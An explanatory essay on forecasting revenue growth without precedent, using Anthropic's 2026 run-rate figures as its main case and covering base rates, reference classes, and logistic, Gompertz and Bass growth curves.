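# Forecasting company growth that has no historical precedent

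## The growth to be forecast and how it is measured

Revenue forecasting means estimating how much a company will sell in a future period. Forecasters usually start from the company's past sales and the record of similar companies. This works well when there are many precedents, but much less well for a company growing faster than any previous company of its size.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, became such a case in 2026. On 6 April Anthropic (2026) announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, more than triple the figure of about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, is recent revenue, usually from the last month or 28 days, scaled up to a full year. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, wrote in *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* that he could not find a company in any industry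 or era that had grown as fast at that level of revenue.

A lot of money depends on how much further Anthropic's revenue grows. The company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and some contracts require the company to pay even for capacity it does not use.

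### Anthropic's revenue, counted two ways

Most of the run-rate figures for 2026 come from Anthropic, which published them alongside fundraising rounds and supply deals. For example, Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that the figure was above $47 billion. The March figure comes from VandeHei. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* attributed the July figure to a person familiar with the company's finances. The September and October figures are based on the prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business to investors before it first sells shares to the public. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, took the October figure from the prospectus's second amendment and calculated the September one.

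| Date | Anthropic's run-rate revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | company statement |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | company statement |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | press |
| 6 April 2026 | above $30 billion | company statement |
| May 2026 | above $47 billion | company statement |
| End of July 2026 | above $65 billion | told to investors, leaked to the press |
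| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | journalist's calculation |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | prospectus, second amendment |

Recognised revenue, by contrast, is the revenue a company booked in a past period under accounting rules. The prospectus's first amendment, filed on 2 November, gives it for the second quarter, the third quarter and the first half of the year (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). First-quarter revenue is the first-half figure minus the second-quarter figure.

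| Quarter of 2026 | Recognised revenue | The same, times four |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion |

At the end of the first quarter, Anthropic's revenue could accurately be reported as either $30 billion or $4.7 billion. The first figure is a run rate, which gives the annual pace of sales at the end of the period. The second is recognised revenue, which adds up everything sold during the quarter, including the weeks when the pace was still $9 billion or $14 billion a year. A simple calculation shows that the two are consistent. If a run rate climbs from $9 billion to $30 billion over three months at a constant percentage pace, it averages about $17.4 billion a year, which gives $4.4 billion for the quarter. Anthropic booked $4.73 billion. The small surplus is expected, because a run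 rate based on the previous 28 days lags a fast-growing business by about two weeks.

The tripling is therefore a run-rate figure, and the accounts show slightly slower growth. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. Of that, $787 million came in the second quarter, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and $1.38 billion in the third. Revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was $197 million, so revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was presumably between $197 million and $787 million. That leaves roughly $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Recognised revenue thus grew between two and three times from that quarter to the next.

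The prospectus also defines the term. Anthropic multiplies the usage fees of the last 28 days by 13, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. With invented numbers, $5 billion of usage fees and $1.3 billion of monthly subscriptions would give $65 billion + $15.6 billion, or $80.6 billion. Reuters Breakingviews had reported the same formula in May, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, so the figures since the spring probably share one definition.

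Usage fees make the run rate volatile. Customers who pay by consumption can double their spending one month and halve it the next, and the formula multiplies that spending by 13. In May, Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous claim, first published by Axios, that one corporate client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month because nobody had set usage limits. If the claim is true, that client added about $6 billion to the run rate. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the run rate is neither a forecast nor a substitute for recognised revenue, that no outsider has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. The company also expects run-rate growth to slow, perhaps sharply.

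Run rates show a change in growth sooner than recognised revenue does, but they are noisy, and the company chooses when to publish them. Recognised revenue arrives weeks late and smooths out changes, but it follows accounting rules. When the two show growth moving in different directions, recognised revenue is more trustworthy.

### Gross and net booking

Many customers buy Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell it and keep a fee. Anthropic can book such a sale gross, counting everything the customer paid as revenue and the platform's fee as an expense, or net, counting only what remains after the fee. Suppose a customer spends $100 and the platform keeps $25 (an invented figure). Revenue is $100 if booked gross and $75 if booked net, and profit is the same either way.

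Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found in the prospectus that Anthropic reports revenue from marketplace sales gross, counting the full amount customers pay as revenue and the marketplaces' fees as expenses. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, counts only its own share of sales through cloud platforms, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*. Comparing the published figures therefore makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both used the same method. Analysts often add the two figures to gauge the whole industry, but that total combines two different measures of revenue.

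The choice between gross and net revenue affects growth rates less than levels. Gross and net revenue grow at the same rate as long as the cloud platforms' share of a company's sales stays the same, but their growth rates differ when that share changes. For example, if a company sells $100 directly in one year, and in the next sells $100 directly plus $100 through platforms that keep a quarter, its gross revenue doubles while its net revenue rises by 75%.

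### OpenAI as the second case

You and Bye put OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. In the spring of 2026, the company reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year, which Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* compared with Anthropic's $30 billion run rate. Until recently, tripling in a year from a base of $13 billion would itself have been a record.

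The autumn figures are less clear. In September many news outlets reported a run rate of about $70 billion. In early October the Financial Times cut its figure from about $68 billion to $50 billion, blaming a miscalculation (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*), and the Nasdaq share index fell 1.25% on the news. Sources told Axios that month that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If so, most of the $20 billion gap is the difference between gross and net revenue, and the two companies were about level at the end of September, at roughly $70 billion each, whereas the published figures put Anthropic 40% ahead. It is unclear which explanation is right.

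The corrected figure changed little afterwards. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December 2026. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If the report is right, the second-fastest case on record went from tripling in a year to no growth within one autumn, though two months of leaked figures are weak evidence of a plateau.

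### A bad input and what it does

Later filings show that a September 2026 press report was wrong to put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion. A run rate of $65 billion at the end of July means that Anthropic sold about $5.4 billion that month. If the run rate had then climbed smoothly to $100 billion by the end of September, sales would have been about $13.5 billion over those two months and $19 billion for the quarter. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion for the quarter, close to the roughly $16.7 billion implied by a climb from $65 billion to $71 billion. On 31 October the run rate was still only $81 billion.

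An input that is 40% too high can make a one-year extrapolation eleven times too high. A rise from $65 billion to $71 billion in two months is 9%, and six more such steps lead to about $120 billion a year later. If the second figure is wrongly given as $100 billion, the rise is 54%, and six more such steps lead to $1.3 trillion. The error raises both the starting level and the growth rate, and the growth rate has by far the larger effect.

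Leaked figures can be accurate. At a private meeting in October, Anthropic's executives told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which was within 1% of the filed figure. But that figure covered a completed quarter, and run rates leave more room for confusion about dates and definitions. You and Bye warn that growth rates calculated from such reports are too uncertain to take literally.

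### Measuring speed

Anthropic's run rate grew by $21 billion from the end of 2025 to early April, $35 billion from then to the end of July and $16 billion in the three months after that. On an ordinary chart it seems to shoot up and then rise more gently, and the middle period looks the most impressive. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from $10 billion to $20 billion is as tall as the step from $40 billion to $80 billion, and steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. On that scale the rise to April, a factor of 3.3, is taller than the rise from April to July, a factor of 2.2, although it took less time. The curve has been flattening since the spring, which means percentage growth has slowed.

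The log growth rate puts a number on the slope. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of two values, divided by the time between them:

g = ln(later value ÷ earlier value) ÷ time

Anthropic's log growth rate, g, from the end of 2025 to 6 April was ln(30 ÷ 9) ÷ 3.2 months, or 0.38 a month. A constant g means exponential growth. Business writers more often use the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would take a quantity from its first value to its last. OpenAI's rise from $13 billion to $40 billion in a year is a compound rate of 208% and a log growth rate of 1.12 a year. The log rate is easier to use because rates for successive periods add up.

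Doubling time is an easier way to picture the same growth rate. It equals ln 2, or about 0.69, divided by the log growth rate, so a quantity that grows at a log rate of 0.38 a month doubles every 1.8 months.

| Period in 2026 | Log growth rate per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year to 6 April | 0.38 | 1.8 months |
| 6 April to end of July | 0.20 | 3.4 months |
| End of July to 31 October | 0.07 | 9.5 months |

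Growth in recognised revenue also slowed. Revenue rose by a factor of 2.4 from the first quarter to the second and by a factor of 1.5 from the second to the third. Cape Fear Advisors, working from the first version of the prospectus, noted that the third quarter was the first on record to add fewer dollars of revenue than the one before. In October alone, however, the run rate rose 14%, a pace that would double it in a little over five months. One strong month in a 28-day measure may be the start of a new acceleration or may be noise, and the data up to 31 October are not enough to tell which.

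### Measuring uncertainty and error

A single-number forecast is nearly always wrong, so a careful forecaster adds a forecast interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Someone might forecast a run rate of $100 billion for some date, with an 80% interval from $67 billion to $150 billion, a factor of 1.5 in either direction. An outcome of $160 billion would not prove the interval wrong, because one outcome in five should fall outside it. But if 40 of 100 outcomes fell outside their 80% intervals, the intervals would be too narrow.

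Percentage errors penalize high forecasts more than low ones. If revenue turns out to be $100 billion, a forecast of $200 billion was 100% too high and a forecast of $50 billion was 50% too low, although both were wrong by a factor of two. Percentages also limit the penalty for pessimism, since a revenue forecast can't be more than 100% too low. The log error avoids both problems. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of outcome to forecast, which is −0.69 for the high forecast, +0.69 for the low one, and zero for a perfect forecast.

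### Four ways to extend the curve

Forecasters have four main ways to project a series like Anthropic's. They can look up what happened to past companies of similar size and growth rate, and use the frequency of each outcome as its probability. They can fit an S-curve, which rises faster and faster until a midpoint, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. They can work back from outside limits, such as the total amount customers could spend or the computing capacity the company can obtain. Or they can use trend continuation, extending the recent growth rate until the data show a change.

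## Past companies as a guide to the odds

To forecast from past companies, a forecaster first sets aside everything particular about the company in question. She picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply odds, and looks up the base rate, the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If 2 of 1,000 comparable companies grew as fast as a business plan requires, the plan's starting odds are 1 in 500, and its backers have to justify any higher estimate.

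### The inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this procedure in 1979 as a remedy for optimism. Kahneman illustrated it with a story from his own work, retold by the investment site The Smart Investor. About a year into writing a textbook and curriculum, he asked his team how much longer they would need, and they settled on around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The two-year estimate was an inside view, based on the details of the case, and Fox's answer was an outside view, based on what happened to others in the same position.

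Professional investors make the same mistake. Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer asked private equity investors to forecast the return on a deal they were considering, then to recall two similar past deals and write down their returns. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) reports that the average forecast was almost 30%, while the remembered deals averaged close to 20%, and that nobody rated the new deal below the old ones. Over 80% of the investors who had forecast a higher return for the new deal lowered their forecast when given the chance.

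The case for the outside view is that inside forecasts err in a predictable direction. About half of new businesses survive for five years, but more than eight in ten founders in one large survey put their own chances at 70% or better. When finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return, the return fell within them a third of the time. AI companies' plans deserve at least as much suspicion, since the people who write them also use them to raise money.

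Analysts' best guesses should vary less than actual growth does, because no analyst can foresee luck. Their forecasts of three-year sales growth for about 1,000 large companies had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, while actual growth rates since 1950 had one of 18.7. Mauboussin and colleagues take this gap as further evidence of overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since some of the gap would remain even if every analyst were perfectly calibrated.

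### Reading off the distribution

*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2024) summarises Kahneman and Tversky's five-step procedure. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds how its outcomes were distributed, makes a forecast from the details of the case itself, estimates how reliable such forecasts are, and moves the forecast towards the class average. The less reliable the forecast, the further it should move.

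*The Base Rate Book* gives the distributions of sales growth. Its data cover the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value in each year from 1950 to 2015, including companies that no longer exist. The tables group the companies by sales and show how many grew at each inflation-adjusted rate over one, three, five and ten years. Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion would put it in the top group, companies with sales above $50 billion in 2015 dollars.

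| Horizon | Cases | Median growth a year | Share above 20% a year | Share above 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,484 | 2.1% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 3 years | 2,152 | 1.5% | 2.7% | none |
| 5 years | 1,810 | 1.5% | 0.9% | none |
| 10 years | 1,099 | 1.1% | none | none |

If anything, these figures overstate the odds. The data do not separate acquisitions from a company's own growth, so some of the 32 companies that grew more than 45% in a year may have grown by acquiring others. Each row also leaves out companies that disappeared before the period ended, and about half of all public companies disappear within ten years of listing, mostly through mergers.

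### The shrinkage formula

The last step, moving the forecast towards the average, has a simple formula:

estimate = class average + factor × (observed − class average)

The shrinkage factor ranges from 0, where the forecaster uses only the class average, to 1, where she uses only the case. Mauboussin and colleagues apply it to a fund manager who returned 12% in a year when similar funds averaged 8%. One year's return is mostly luck, so they set the factor at 0.10 and estimate the manager's true level at 8% + 0.10 × 4%, or 8.4%.

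The correlation between results in one period and the next approximates the factor well, meaning the share of a company's gap from the median that the forecast should keep. For sales growth, this correlation is low, at 0.30 from one year to the next, 0.17 between successive three-year periods and 0.19 between five-year periods. If a company's sales grew 50% last year and the median company grows 5.8%, the estimate for next year is 5.8% + 0.30 × 44.2%, or about 19%. If the company had averaged 50% a year over three years, the estimate for the next three would be about 13% a year. For forecasts of three years or more, the book recommends starting from the median and looking for reasons to move away from it.

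The formula is unreliable when the observed growth is far outside the range of the reference class. Anthropic's recognised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, an increase of about 1,130%. With the one-year factor of 0.30 and the 2.1% median for the largest companies, the formula predicts growth of 340% over the next year, which no company near that size has come close to. The factor was not meant for growth that extreme. Mauboussin and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest 2% of growth rates before they calculated the correlation, and their chart stops at about 90%. If Anthropic's growth is capped at 90%, the formula predicts 28%. Because the result changes from 28% to 340% depending on how one outlier is treated, the formula is little help in setting a central forecast for Anthropic. The table of past outcomes does not have this problem.

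### OpenAI's five-year plan

*Bayes and Base Rates*, which Mauboussin and Callahan wrote at the investment bank Morgan Stanley in February 2026, is the most thorough use of base rates on an AI company. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion for 2029. Its 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, so meeting that projection required compound annual growth of 108% for five years.

Mauboussin and Callahan looked at American public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. Between 1950 and 2024, 2,229 such companies produced 18,897 five-year records. Growth averaged 7.0% a year with a standard deviation of 10.6%, which puts OpenAI's plan about 9.5 standard deviations above the mean. No company in the class had grown that fast. If growth rates followed a bell curve, such growth would be practically impossible, but Mauboussin and Callahan note that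 real growth rates include more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts. They also refuse to start from a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could ever raise it. The usual substitutes for zero put the chance below 0.1%.

They then raised the odds because of two facts. First, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, where TikTok needed nine months, Instagram 28 months and Facebook four and a half years. This is evidence of demand, but many of those users pay nothing. Second, OpenAI's revenue was expected to rise about 250% in 2025, to about $13 billion. Steady growth of 108% a year would have produced only $7.7 billion that year, so the 2029 target now required growth of about 83% a year for the remaining four years.

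Since growth usually slows as companies get bigger, Mauboussin and Callahan ran the test again from the new starting point. OpenAI had also projected sales of $200 billion for 2030, which meant growth of 72.7% a year from 2025. Among almost 3,700 records of companies starting with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion, none had grown that fast. They widened the class to every company with sales of at least $6.5 billion, more than 16,400 records, and still found none.

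The pattern behind the second test has not held for AI so far. You and Bye found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, so growth sped up as revenue rose. OpenAI's revenue growth in 2026 has also been well above 72.7%.

Mauboussin and Callahan conclude that the plan has a low probability of success and that fast adoption raises it, but they don't give the updated probability. This matters because odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 are both "low", yet an investor would act very differently on them. They started from base rates but left the size of the update to judgement.

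They applied the same method to the software company Oracle. Its managers forecast that cloud revenue would rise from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. No company with sales of $5.6 billion or more had ever grown that fast for that long. Oracle had signed contracts for much of the revenue, which is a better reason to raise the odds than a popular product. But its customers might still fail to pay, and the data centres might be late. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on 16,000 large projects, which provide another reference class for the data centres. Of these projects, 47.9% came in on budget, 8.5% on budget and on time, and 0.5% on budget, on time and with the promised benefits.

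### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, looked at the narrower question of how often an American company has gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within ten years. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that Epoch found seven cases in fifty years. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and Google took ten. OpenAI was then planning to do it in three or four years.

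Growing tenfold in seven years requires growth of 39% a year, and doing it in three years requires 115%. Anthropic's run rate went from about $9 billion to about $81 billion in ten months. Comparing that with the older companies' annual sales slightly favors Anthropic, since a growing company's run rate is higher than its annual sales, but this can't explain the difference between seven years and one.

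The count has two weaknesses. Tesla's reported revenue had not reached $100 billion in any year up to 2025, so Epoch must have rounded or adjusted the figures. More importantly, calculating a base rate from the seven successes requires knowing how many companies tried. Epoch names two companies that reached $10 billion quickly and have not passed $40 billion, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, but the article gives no total.

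The forecasting firm FutureSearch used a similar list to argue that growth is getting faster. Microsoft took 28 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 6. On this list the time falls by about 40% a decade. But all five were chosen because they succeeded, so the list cannot show how likely such growth is. At most it suggests that the best cases are getting faster.

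### Tesla's decade

In February 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for ten years from an expected base of $6 billion. That would have meant sales of about $346 billion in 2025. Mauboussin and colleagues used this as their worked example a year later. Among 3,898 ten-year records of companies that started with sales of $4.5 billion to $7 billion, none showed growth of more than 35% a year. Six showed growth of 30% to 35%, and another 20 showed growth of 25% to 30%.

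Tesla's revenue in 2025 was $94.8 billion, according to the annual accounts on edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings. Revenue had grown 31.8% a year from the $6 billion base, or roughly 28% after inflation, which is the measure the tables use. That puts Tesla in the 25–30% bin. Musk's goal was out of reach, as the tables indicated, and sales ended at little more than a quarter of it. Even so, only about 1 company in 150 in the class had grown as fast as Tesla.

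If a forecaster had needed a single number from the tables, however, the class median of 3.7% a year after inflation would have put Tesla's 2025 sales at about $12 billion. Shrinking Musk's 50% towards that median with the five-year factor of 0.19 would have given about 12% a year, or $25 billion.

| Forecast from 2015 | Tesla's sales in 2025 | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's goal | $346 billion | −1.3 |
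| Musk's goal, shrunk towards the median | about $25 billion | +1.3 |
| Class median | about $12 billion | +2.1 |
| Actual | $94.8 billion | |

Musk's goal was too high by a factor of 3.7, the shrunk forecast was too low by about the same factor, and the class median was furthest off. This doesn't justify trusting ambitious goals more. People remember Tesla because it grew, and a fair test would include every company whose chief executive set such a goal in 2015. The class median may well have been more accurate than most of those goals.

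The result also depends on when the forecast is scored. Tesla's revenue rose 51% in 2022 and reached $96.8 billion in 2023, which meant it had grown 42% a year from the 2015 base. Someone who scored the forecast then, after eight years, would have thought Musk nearly right, but revenue stopped growing after that. The 2015 base is also uncertain, because $6 billion was an estimate made when the year had barely begun. If sales that year were nearer $4 billion, growth over the decade was about 37% a year before inflation.

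### Amazon and the drift of base rates

The tables failed more clearly for Amazon, which had sales of $136 billion in 2016. In March 2017 *The Economist* asked whether investors were too optimistic about the company. It cited an analyst who expected 16% growth a year until 2025, and the work behind *The Base Rate Book*, which had found no company with sales of $100 billion or more that grew that fast for so long.

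Amazon's sales grew 31% a year to reach $232.9 billion in 2018. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) reported that analysts expected Amazon's annualized sales to exceed $515 billion by the second quarter of 2022, a level the supposedly optimistic forecast had it reaching in 2025. Although the 2022 figure was an estimate, Amazon had already grown enough for Mauboussin and Callahan to write that it was on course to outgrow any company in seventy years of data.

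Their explanation is that companies increasingly invest in software, designs and other intangible assets. A factory can serve only so many customers, but a program costs almost nothing to copy, so a successful software company can grow faster than a successful manufacturer. It can also collapse faster, because few people want the old version once a better one exists. Revenue at the phone maker BlackBerry fell by 26.7% a year for a decade. If this explanation is right, the distribution of growth rates should be widening at both ends. They compared American industries between 1984 and 2020 and found what they expected. Median growth over five years was 10.4% a year in healthcare, which relies most on intangible assets, 7.9% in technology and 5.0% in manufacturing. The standard deviation was also highest in healthcare and lowest in manufacturing.

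This difference between industries is only indirect evidence of a change over time. Some base rates have been stable. Slater (2025), in *Back to Blue Sky and Base Rates*, found that between 1984 and 2013 about 5% of large American stocks rose at least fivefold in any five-year period. When he repeated the exercise on a broader index for the next decade, the top 5% had returned at least four and a half times their starting value. These figures are for share prices, and sales may behave differently. Mauboussin and Callahan still think forecasters use base rates too little.

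### Choosing the class

A company's estimated odds depend on which group of past companies the forecaster compares it with. Forecasters usually group companies by size because growth varies much less among large companies. *The Base Rate Book* reports that three-year growth rates have a standard deviation of 40% among companies with sales below $325 million and about 10% among those above $50 billion, so comparing a large startup with all startups will make it look far too promising.

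The natural next step is to filter by sector, but each filter leaves fewer cases. In the American data for 1984 to 2020, companies with sales of $50 billion to $100 billion had median five-year growth of 3.3% a year before adjusting for inflation, across 629 records. Among the technology companies in that group, the median was 6.1%, from only 48 records. Narrowing the group to technology companies nearly doubles the median, but the result still has little bearing on a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

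Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer suggest similarity-based forecasting, in which the forecaster keeps the whole reference class but gives the most similar cases more weight. This avoids the common habit of reasoning from one vivid analogy ("the next Google") and uses more information than a plain average. For Anthropic, though, most of the weight would fall on a few companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon, so the odds would depend heavily on who assigned the weights.

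Theising and colleagues ran the largest test of how to choose a reference class, using 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company in each year, they found the past companies closest to it on a single characteristic, such as sales, operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) or the ratio of share price to earnings. They used the later growth of those past companies as the forecast distribution, then checked where the company's actual growth fell in it. If the forecast odds are accurate, a tenth of companies should land in the bottom tenth of their distributions, half in the lower half, and so on.

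The best characteristic was the change in operating margin over several past years, followed by the margin itself. One-year forecasts based on the six-year change had stated percentiles that were off by an average of only 0.17 percentage points. Size classes like those in *The Base Rate Book* did clearly worse. Industry codes did worst at one, three and five years, but better than size at ten. Theising and colleagues suggest that margins sum up a company's competitive position. They did not test whether the differences between methods are statistically significant.

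A class made up of every company in the database would come close to passing the test, as long as growth rates in general stayed stable, but it couldn't separate fast growers from slow ones. So the results are useful for identifying classes whose odds are accurate across thousands of companies, but they are a much weaker guide to any one exceptional company. When Theising and colleagues applied the method to Amazon in 2018, all 43 analysts' forecasts for the next year, from 13.9% to 22.8% growth, fell between the 77th and 88th percentiles of its class. They advised the analysts to have good reasons for such optimism. Amazon was then two years into a run of growth that had no precedent in the older tables. The method can't use its best characteristic for Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and has no six-year record of margins.

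## Growth as an S-curve

Base rates only describe how often fast growth has lasted, while S-curves offer an explanation of why it ends. People often take up a new product because others around them already use it, so each buyer helps attract more buyers and sales accelerate. But each purchase also leaves fewer people to win over. Eventually most of the people who will ever want the product have it, and growth fades even if the product is still excellent.

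*Diffusion of New Products*, an article in *Marketing Science*, treats the S-curve as an empirical generalisation because it has recurred across many products and countries. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and found that growth curves were still among the most popular methods. The argument for S-curves is most convincing when a forecaster can count the possible buyers, as a television maker can count households.

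### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which follows from one equation:

y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, such as the number of users, y′ is the speed at which it is rising, and L is the ceiling. The growth constant k is the log growth rate the product would have if there were no ceiling. The bracket is the share of the ceiling that is still unfilled, and the log growth rate falls as that share shrinks. The rate is 95% of k at 5% of the ceiling, half of k at half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling.

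While y is small the bracket is close to 1, and the equation is almost y′ = k · y, which is exponential growth. Dividing both sides of the full equation by y · (1 − y/L) and integrating gives

ln(y ÷ (L − y)) = k · (t − t₀)

where t is time and t₀ is the date of the midpoint. In words, the ratio of people who have adopted to people who have not grows exponentially from start to finish. Solving for y gives the curve itself:

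y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Absolute growth is fastest at the midpoint, where y is half of L and rises by k · L ÷ 4 a year. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 ÷ k years. A product that triples every year early on has a k of 1.1, so it makes that climb in four years.

### The Gompertz curve

The logistic is symmetrical, with as much growth after the midpoint as before it. In the Gompertz curve, the usual alternative, growth starts to slow much earlier and then takes longer to die out. Its equation is

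y′ = c · y · ln(L/y)

In a Gompertz curve, the log growth rate is proportional to the distance from the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, and it falls by the same percentage every year. Growth stops speeding up at 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% in a logistic curve.

The table compares three invented companies that each start with revenue of $1 billion and the same growth rate. Two of them have a ceiling of $100 billion.

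| Years later | Exponential | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2 | $9 billion | $8.3 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 3 | $27 billion | $21 billion | $10 billion |
| 4 | $81 billion | $45 billion | $17 billion |
| 6 | $729 billion | $88 billion | $33 billion |

For two years, the company growing logistically is hard to tell apart from the one growing exponentially. Later on, the choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve matters just as much. Suppose a company's yearly gain in dollars peaks when its revenue is $60 billion. A logistic curve would put the revenue ceiling at $120 billion, and a Gompertz curve would put it at $163 billion. Early data are seldom enough to determine which curve is right or where the ceiling is.

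### Innovators and imitators

Neither curve explains who buys first, when there is nobody to imitate. The marketing scholar Frank Bass dealt with this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which he tested on eleven household products. In Bass's model some people buy on their own initiative and others buy because they see the product around them:

n = (p + q · N/L) · (L − N)

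N is the number of people who have bought so far, L is the number who ever will, and n is the number of new buyers per year. The second bracket is the number of people who have yet to buy, and the first is the chance that each of them buys in a given year. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that chance that doesn't depend on other people. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much the chance rises as N/L, the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, grows. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic, with q in place of k. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) describes the same split for information, which reaches people directly through mass media and through earlier adopters by word of mouth.

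Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. In the first year about 3% of eventual buyers buy unprompted. The share of existing buyers, s = N/L, then rises, which raises the first bracket and shrinks the second. Sales peak when the two effects balance, at

s = (q − p) ÷ 2q = 0.35 ÷ 0.76 = 46%

and the time this takes is

ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) = 2.54 ÷ 0.41 = 6.2 years

| Years after launch | Eventual buyers reached | Pace of new purchases, as a share of all eventual buyers |
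|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% a year |
| 2 | 9% | 6% a year |
| 4 | 23% | 9% a year |
| 6.2 | 46% | 11% a year |
| 8 | 65% | 10% a year |
| 10 | 81% | 6% a year |

At the peak, imitation accounts for about 85% of purchases. The result is sensitive to the inputs. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes, lists published averages from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q. The example uses the highest p and the lowest q. With the lowest p and the highest q, sales peak after 12.5 years. If q is smaller than p, sales are highest on the first day and then fall, which is typical of blockbuster films.

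Bass found that the model predicted the size and date of the sales peak well on historical data. He also made a long-range forecast for colour television, whose American manufacturers expected the boom to continue. Output in 1966 was heading for 4.5 to 4.7 million sets, about 80% more than the year before. Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, projected 6.5 to 7 million sets for 1967 and thought that sales could rise further, partly because demand tends to spread quickly when few people own a product.

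Sales growth slowed almost at once. Manufacturers had counted on selling more than 7 million sets in 1967, but Time's *Color TV* reported that year that estimates were down by a million. The trade magazine Mart (September 1968) published a forecast of 6 million sales for 1968, so growth had nearly stopped. Television Digest (1971) reported that colour picture tube factories were using only 48% of their capacity by 1970. The Bass model always includes a sales peak when imitation matters more than innovation, and manufacturers had not allowed enough for one in their plans.

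Market saturation was only one cause. Manufacturers blamed tight credit and the threat of higher taxes, and Time thought the high price of a set was the biggest reason. Philco-Ford, which had brought out a set for $299, sold 65% more in the first half of 1967 than a year earlier. Bass's original model assumes a fixed number of eventual buyers, but a lower price can raise that number. When sales level off, they may therefore have reached only the limit for the current price.

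### Fitting by analogy

Forecasters need values for p, q and L to use the model. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) say in *The Bass Model* that a forecaster can estimate all three by regression from as few as four years of sales. They recommend getting L from elsewhere, for example a survey of buyers' intentions, and using sales data only for p and q. But by the time several years of data exist, the company has already made its main investments.

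Fitting by analogy avoids the wait. The forecaster takes p and q from similar products whose curves are complete and combines them with a separate estimate of the market. *DIRECTV*, a study of a satellite television launch, describes an example. In 1992, two years before the service had any subscribers, researchers took their parameters partly from a survey of potential customers and partly from "guessing by analogy". Their five-year forecast was close to actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

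Analogies have the same selection problem as lists of companies that reached $100 billion. Most completed curves belong to products that succeeded, so a forecaster who uses them assumes success. Lilien and colleagues suggest multiplying in a probability of failure, but note that little is known about how sales of failed products behave.

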